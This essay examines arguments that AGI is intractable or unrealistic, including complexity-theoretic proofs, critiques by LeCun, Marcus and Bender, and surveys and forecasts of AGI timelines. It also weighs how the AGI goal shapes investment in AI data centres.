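In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap in the argument. The proof requires Ingenia's method to work on any examples at all, including those from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge have nothing to do with people. But Ingenia's method only needs to work on human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges that form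 shapes, which form objects.

A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. With the same mathematics, the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012.

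They succeed because a learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small pattern anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but is useless for random strings. Nobody knows whether people will find a bias that suits all human behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show that they won't.

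Van Rooij and colleagues could answer with an argument from their own paper, that human thought has no fixed limits because people can have endlessly many different thoughts and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour might be varied enough to include the hard cases. Guerzhoy anticipates this reply, and notes that people can't hold long computations in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier job. The algorithms people carry out may also be mostly known ones, for which computer code already exists. Some behaviour is certainly unlearnable, such as the output of a person using a secret code, but other people can't predict that either, so a machine doesn't need to predict it to match them.

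The hardness also depends to a surprising degree on the limit on program size. In Hirahara's hard cases, the examples fit a simple kind of rule that adds up certain bits of the string and checks whether the total is odd. Hirahara notes that such a rule is easy to find with the procedure used to solve simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a program below the size limit can express it. An engineer with more memory could ignore that question and use a longer program. Some learning problems remain hard without a tight size limit, but proofs of this generally require further assumptions, such as the security of cryptography.

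Most definitions of AGI also require a system only to do the work, not to behave like a person, so proving theorems in a way no mathematician would doesn't count against it. Even on the theorem's own terms, the conclusion about existing systems is hard to believe. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems necessarily fail to meet the low standard in the theorem, yet language models predict the next word of human writing far more often than chance. The theorem concerns what happens as situations get ever more complicated, so success at one size doesn't refute it, but for the same reason it can't show that any particular system has failed.

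Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved AGI unachievable, though he does not claim to have proved the opposite.

### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a computer making random choices can solve quickly with only a small chance of error. It needs this assumption because Hirahara's proof uses randomness, as does the procedure that turns Ingenia's method into a solution of Perfect-vs-Chance. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore put every problem in NP into BPP. The assumption implies the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. Most experts believe both.

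In October 2026 AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, and it held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. For both algorithms, the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than *n*.

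This does not invalidate the theorem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP (Beame, 2024, *CSE 599I Course Notes*), so it can be false while P ≠ NP is true. For example, if the fastest method for 3-SAT took 2^√*n* steps, the hypothesis would be false, but the number of steps would still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. The assumption about BPP can also be true if the hypothesis is false.

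The refutation does make it harder to get from the theorem to the "astronomical" computing resources that van Rooij and colleagues describe. Their theorem rules out only times that grow as a fixed power of *n*, and the remaining possibilities differ enormously. With *n* = 1,000, a method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^301, while one that takes 2^√*n* needs about 3.3 billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. At a million bits, 2^√*n* steps is also impractical, but 2^(*n*^¼) is again only about 3.3 billion. Researchers would usually have assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that an NP-hard problem takes truly exponential time, but they can no longer do so.

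The new algorithms don't make anything easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The algorithms therefore give AI developers no new way to train models.

### What brains show

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible. This is the usual reply to the claim that AGI can't exist, but it doesn't directly contradict van Rooij and colleagues, who grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a program for it exists. They claim that nobody can find the program in a realistic amount of time, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

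Children are a more awkward example for van Rooij and colleagues. A child learns to behave like a person from perhaps twenty years of experience, so at least one kind of learner can do it with a modest amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children the right inductive bias over hundreds of millions of years. The question would then be how hard it is for engineers to find a good bias, which the theorem does not cover.

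Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if a physical process produced human intelligence, and producing it is intractable if P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or evolution was exponentially lucky. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. Both conclusions can be avoided if the problem is intractable in general but manageable in the cases that matter, as with protein folding. Working out the shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids is extremely hard, but evolution has kept the chains that fold reliably, which *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* calls "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". DeepMind's AlphaFold does well on those chains. Producing human intelligence could likewise be a manageable case of a problem that is intractable in general.

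The example of the brain leaves open whether an ordinary computer could do the same. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it couldn't. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds must do something that no ordinary computer can. But to see this, a mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and people often contradict themselves. Nobody has confirmed a process in the brain that a computer couldn't simulate.

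Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give a different reason to think AGI is mathematically impossible. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing in ways that past data don't reveal. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no model people could build will ever capture how such systems behave. They reject the reply that a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical process. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because models may have seen the questions in training and companies optimize for the tests.

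Even if machines can't accurately simulate complex systems, it doesn't follow that AGI is beyond any method. People don't have accurate models of complex systems either. A doctor can't predict exactly how a patient will respond to a drug, and a driver can't predict what every cyclist will do, but both manage by watching and adjusting. A machine only has to cope as well as they do, and Waymo's cars already cope with city traffic. The complaint that benchmark scores reflect memorized answers is often fair, but memorization can't explain new mathematical proofs, which were in nobody's training data.

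AGI by some method is therefore very probably possible, but we can't infer from the brain when people will build it or how much it will cost. A brain needs only about 20 watts to run, less than many light bulbs, but evolving one took a whole planet and a few billion years.

### Falling returns from scaling

The claim that present methods can't produce AGI requires less proof than the claim that no method can. It leads to predictions about what language models will be unable to do, and several of those predictions are now old enough to check.

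Critics of scaling argue that each further improvement costs more than the last. This is true, and the developers said so first. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as the computing power *C* used for training increases. They found that the error is roughly proportional to

*C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. But prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, because a small reduction can make a program that almost worked start working.

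In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling would not deliver reliable reasoning. A year later GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on professional exams, so progress had not yet stalled. Marcus's argument looked stronger in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 87%.

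Scaling up text prediction did run into falling returns, and critics deserve some credit for expecting this, but they were wrong that progress would stall as a result. Developers began to spend computing power on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer. Soon afterwards, models did well on the ARC grid puzzles, where four years of growth in model size had brought little progress. The new methods may have falling returns of their own, but METR had seen no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

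### World models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a more specific objection. He thinks text contains too little information to learn what he calls a world model, which lets people plan by imagining the results of different actions. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as was used to train the largest language models by 2024. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well, so that much visual data can't be essential.

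Guerzhoy (2026) points out that a large enough neural network could in principle represent a world model, so the claim is about whether a network can learn one from text. LeCun gave an example in a January 2022 interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

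Experiments on small models give mixed evidence on whether networks learn accurate models of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that fit the altered board. It had learned a model of the board. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. A network can therefore do very well on familiar tasks even when its model of the world is badly wrong.

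LeCun also argued from 2023 that long answers were bound to go wrong. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *N* words stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*N*

If *e* is 0.1% and *N* is 10,000, the chance of making no errors is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often detect an error and backtrack, and they now produce correct proofs after far more than 10,000 words of reasoning. Errors still accumulate when they go undetected, which is one reason agents are less reliable on messy work.

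LeCun's predictions about language models have mostly failed. His general point that planning requires a model of the world has held up better, because GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC games by writing down how each one worked. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models from video and other sensory data. Its methods may work better for robots, where language models have helped least.

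### Symbols

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need the explicit rules and variables of traditional programming. The rule for adding *x* and *y* works for any two numbers, but a system that learns only from examples may fail on numbers longer than those in the examples. Guerzhoy notes that the simplest language models, which choose each word using a fixed number of preceding words, can't add arbitrary numbers. Critics who call modern language models "stochastic parrots" are in effect comparing them to those simple models.

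In May 2022 Marcus listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. One was translating arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with versions in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Two showcase results don't establish that AI can translate arbitrary proofs, but the prediction looks unlikely to hold until 2029.

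It is harder to say whether this counts for or against Marcus. Lean is entirely symbolic, and so are the programs Astra wrote to plan its routes through the ARC games. AI has become more capable partly by using the sort of tools he recommended. But Marcus wanted designers to build symbolic machinery into AI, whereas trained networks learned to write and use it themselves. They can also do a lot without it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from both DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working entirely in ordinary language.

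Symbolic tools are therefore very useful, especially for checking results, but the evidence is against the claim that networks can't reason without built-in symbols. Marcus was right to expect hybrids to do well, but companies didn't have to abandon language models to build them.

### Bodies

Others think that intelligence needs a body, or at least some contact with the things that words refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate them. When a bear attacks, one islander asks for help building a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful reply. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model of the time, the same request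 and got nonsense.

Current models give sensible advice about using sticks to fend off a bear. Bender and Koller could reply that the model still doesn't understand the advice and that the reader supplies the meaning. That may be true, but their argument would then be about understanding, while the islander facing the bear cares about whether the advice is useful. They could reply more convincingly that today's models learn from images as well as text, so these models no longer test what text alone can teach. Even so, the models give this advice without having bodies or any experience of handling sticks.

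Another prediction about bodies has held up much better. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Nearly four decades later, AI proves famous conjectures, while household robots make mistakes when tidying a kitchen. Marcus also predicted that AI would not be able to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2029, and that prediction looks much safer than his one about proofs.

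A body therefore doesn't seem necessary for most mental work, though physical work probably does require practice in the physical world. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter includes physical jobs, so slow progress in robotics would delay AGI under that definition, but it would not delay a system that could do everything a person can do at a desk.

### A moving target

The claim that language models will never reach AGI meant something different in 2020, when GPT-3 predicted text and did little else. Since then, developers have added training on human feedback, tools such as search engines and code interpreters, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, long reasoning and, most recently, memory for long tasks. Each addition removed a limitation that critics had correctly identified.

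Some of the additions change what the system can do even in theory. A network performs a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such a network can solve only a rather limited class of problems if it must answer immediately. If it can first write out intermediate steps, and their number grows as a fixed power of the question's length, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. Their result shows what a network could do with the right internal settings, which training may not find. But even if GPT-3 couldn't do something in one step, we can conclude little from that about a model that takes 50,000 steps and can run programs.

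With reinforcement learning, a language model is also no longer limited to imitating what people have written, which was the main assumption behind many older criticisms. A model rewarded for correct proofs can find ones that no person has thought of. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't describe this kind of training well, because it is about learning from examples of human behaviour.

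Both sides can exploit the change. A critic can say that pure language models failed and that every success since 2024 belongs to something else. An enthusiast can call anything a company builds next a "present method", so the claim that present methods are enough can't be refuted. A fair prediction has to include a date and the techniques it covers. The prediction that a network trained only to predict text will not become AGI is probably true, but no leading company is still trying that.

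For the argument about money, whether a new technique counts as a present method matters less than how much existing technology it would replace. Developers built long reasoning and tool use on top of existing language models and ran them on the same kinds of chips, so the earlier spending was not wasted. The ability to keep learning on the job might be added in the same way, or it might need a new design. In that case, much of the money spent on training today's models would have bought only a few years of useful products, though the data centres could still run their successors.

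## What do AI researchers believe, and how have forecasts fared?

People who call AGI unrealistic often cite a survey rather than a technical argument. The survey is part of a March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's oldest scientific societies. The report combines chapters by 24 experienced researchers with answers from 475 people in AAAI's wider community (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

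When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* applies that figure to all 475 participants, but they could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and about 110 to 200 of those chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

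### From "unlikely" to "unrealistic"

Ticong (2025) reported the result in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, under a headline that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an "unrealistic goal". Ticong first explains that the researchers meant AGI built with existing technology, but then drops this condition when warning that large investments could go to waste if AGI is unrealistic "as the AI researchers claim". Ticong also cites an estimate that big technology companies would spend $371 billion on data centres and computing in 2025.

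The researchers had not claimed that. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI, a 60% chance that AGI will need a new idea that somebody eventually finds, and a 20% chance that nobody ever builds it. She would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question while thinking AGI 80% likely. Investing in scaling wouldn't be foolish even with a 20% chance of success, since venture capitalists routinely back companies that will probably fail.

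Other parts of the report suggest that many respondents doubted the method more than the goal. When AAAI asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, the older kind built from explicit rules, 61.8% said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presented the survey as support for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The AAAI report's chapter on robots says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building ones that perform at or above human level.

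The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is closer to the result, although "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. What counts as "current" also changes quickly. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length were new and agents could do little, so the 76% figure that people quote in late 2026 reflects a judgement about much weaker systems.

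AAAI also asked about priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. This is better evidence for the critics because it concerns what the field should aim at, but it doesn't show that the 77% think AGI is unrealistic. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and fears it would give the same answer. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

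Gizmodo reports that 79% of respondents also thought public perceptions of AI didn't match reality, and 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research. Of those, 74% thought hype was driving the direction of research.

### Two dates, 69 years apart

AAAI did not ask researchers for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey that did. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers are from October 2023. The team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and gave random groups different versions of the questions.

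One version of the question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another version concerned "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

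Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before giving a date, people who got the occupations version had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. The tasks version also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

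The form of the question also mattered. Some researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and others gave the probability for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when researchers named a year and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys like this one treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. These results support the objection, since many respondents probably had no settled date in mind before the survey.

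Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer, because any bias in the wording should be similar each time. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year drop happened in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The date for full automation fell from 2164 to 2116 over the same period. Both definitions include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people, so AGI defined as matching people at mental work could arrive before either date.

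### What experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

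In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall forecast is later. Multiplying by 80%, their estimate of the chance that it does, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. The experts were also forecasting when a majority of a panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. Even so, people who see a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years and an 80% chance within the century don't think the goal is unrealistic, though they don't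 expect to reach it as soon as the AI companies do.

Average forecasts of AI's impact rose in the nine months before this survey, though most individuals barely changed their minds. The institute measures impact on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

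AI nearly reached one of their year-end forecasts within three weeks of the survey opening. The institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what doubling every seven months would give. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent trend, would give about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

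The same experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. To grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in mid-2030, it would have to double only about once every 34 months. It seems more likely that many of the experts never compared their two answers than that they expected such a sharp slowdown.

An earlier round of the panel asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems each carrying a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in November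 2026, about 14 years before the deadline.

The proof is modest evidence in favour of the more optimistic experts. It was 2.7 times as likely on a forecast of 81% as on one of 30%, but a single event can't refute a forecast of 30%. The speed is stronger evidence, because few people who gave AI a 30% chance of succeeding within 15 years can have expected it to succeed in little more than a year.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

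The clearest case of people underestimating AI is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest ones, expected AI to take at least several years to solve them. OpenAI's o3 scored about 24% on the benchmark in December 2024, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

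Epoch AI had meanwhile added Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

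Researchers have also underestimated how soon AI would gain more ordinary skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python programs around 2027. Models could do this within a year or two of that forecast.

### Forecasts that were too bold

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake by expecting progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. According to AAAI's report, promises of this kind caused several AI "winters", periods when the field fell out of favour.

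Driverless cars are a more recent example. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Neither happened. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, so the technology works, but it took years longer than its promoters expected and has reached only some cities. Researchers were too optimistic as well. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date for automating truck driving moved later between 2016 and 2023, as did the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the original survey.

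Some predicted dates for AGI have already passed. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a later forecast of his, AGI by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, so that forecast can come true only under one of the looser definitions of AGI.

Seventy years of failed predictions support the sceptics less than they seem to. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2040, and that every January since 1956 somebody has predicted that it wouldn't arrive that year. That person will have been right 84 times out of 85 without knowing anything about AI. The failures are a good reason to distrust people who name a year with confidence, but they are little evidence of whether the next ten years will be like the last seventy.

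### One year of forecasts, scored

A fairer test is to collect many forecasts in advance and score all of them. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
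|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

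Half of these unusually bullish forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 17 years earlier than the researchers in Grace's survey expected. They still underestimated progress on two of the four benchmarks and predicted only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The starting revenue figure was a few months old, which explains part of the error, but sales also grew almost fivefold in a year. That growth doesn't show that AGI is near, but it counts against the idea that only benchmark scores were improving.

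Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Skill at predicting scores is therefore little help in judging whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2050. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about how much work will remain once models have mastered the benchmarks. According to the 2026 review of the field, no expert can have a track record at predicting AGI itself.

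### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The dates depend heavily on who gives them:

| Group | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest forecasters | around the start of 2025 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2030 |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | February 2026 | AGI, as the website defines it | 2033 |
| Researchers in Grace's survey | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
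| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals at desk work | 2050, if it comes this century |

Different definitions can't explain all of this. The AI Digest forecasters and Grace's researchers judged the same milestone, and the experts of 2026 gave a late date for an easier one. The AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and people who follow a newsletter about AI trends have usually already decided that AI is important. Three quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

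Toby Walsh, who doubted that Astra was AGI, described this kind of selection nearly a decade earlier in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), when he discussed a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The survey had 170 respondents, 72 of whom had attended a conference on AGI. Delegates at that conference were more likely to reply (64% did, compared with 31% of everyone who was sent the survey), and they typically gave earlier dates. Only 29 respondents were among the most cited researchers in the field.

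AAAI's survey may be biased in the other direction. Its respondents were mostly academics, and few universities can afford to train the largest models. Researchers who have spent their careers on symbolic methods also have a professional interest in those methods proving necessary. According to the report, the community learned after the AI winters to avoid speculating about the future. That habit protects scientists' reputations but could make them slow to notice when the speculation starts coming true. Henry Kautz, who led one of the report's chapters, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers' perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. If time horizons double every four months, someone a year behind is thinking of models with an eighth of the current horizon.

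The heads of AI companies have the most obvious interest in predicting AGI soon. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to tobacco executives discussing tobacco's safety and calls their statements a weak data point. The comparison is a little unfair, because tobacco companies played down the dangers of their product, while several AI executives say theirs could be catastrophic. Still, it is sensible to give more weight to what the companies let outsiders measure than to the dates their executives announce.

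The charity 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages many people to work on AI risk, compared forecasts from five groups of experts and found that all five had come to expect AGI sooner in recent years. It judged none of the forecasts especially reliable, and concluded that they don't show AGI will arrive before 2030 but don't rule it out either.

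## Does the AGI goal steer investment?

AI executives who predict AGI soon are often raising money at the same time, and critics think the predictions bring in the money. Their claim that the AGI goal misdirects investment depends on this link, because the goal can't have misdirected spending on data centres that companies would have built anyway.

### The sums

Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, which for AI companies are mostly data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on such assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives their plans for 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion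 for Meta. The total could reach $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more. These figures include some spending that isn't for AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The companies have promised far more for later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total isn't comparable with one year's spending, because some of the leases run for 30 years and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres.

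The companies that build the leading models are much smaller, but they are growing fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge because notes that convert into shares had become more valuable. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic's revenue therefore covered nearly all its operating costs, while OpenAI's covered about half and its investors paid the rest.

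Anthropic has also committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing power. This overlaps with the $3 trillion, because the large technology companies are building some of the data centres that Anthropic has agreed to rent.

### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made the critics' fullest case in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). It argues that AI companies make ever more spending on computing power seem reasonable by constantly saying that AGI is close. Only a few companies have that much computing power, so the spending strengthens those that already dominate. More modest projects can't compete, because their supporters have to explain how they would solve a particular problem, whereas AGI might solve anything. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has defended data centres' harm to the climate on the grounds that AGI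 has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now adds that people who warn about AGI help to sell it, because they too portray AI as enormously powerful.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term is vague and that people define it to suit their own business arrangements. They also argue that the promise of AGI lets executives collect billions from investors and taxpayers without having to answer for the results.

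Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that if nobody says what AGI is or how to measure it, companies can present almost any new product as a step towards it, and no result would give investors a reason to stop. He uses the term "generality debt" for putting off difficult decisions in the hope that AGI will make them later. He directs his warning mainly at governments, since the public bears the consequences when policymakers believe the hype.

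These critics have good evidence that companies use AGI to ask for money, but much less that investors provide it for that reason. A company that promised AGI in every speech might still get its money from investors who had looked only at its sales. All three pieces also date from the first half of 2025, before Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold. Hanna and Bender described ChatGPT as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words, and doubted that such programs could do important economic work, a position that was much easier to defend then than it is now.

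### Buying a chance at a huge prize

The clearest case of the AGI goal steering investment is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, yet by March 2025 it was worth $30 billion, according to a newspaper headline cited by AI Now. Demand for the company's products can't explain that valuation, because it had none. But it had raised only about $3 billion by that spring, less than 1% of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026.

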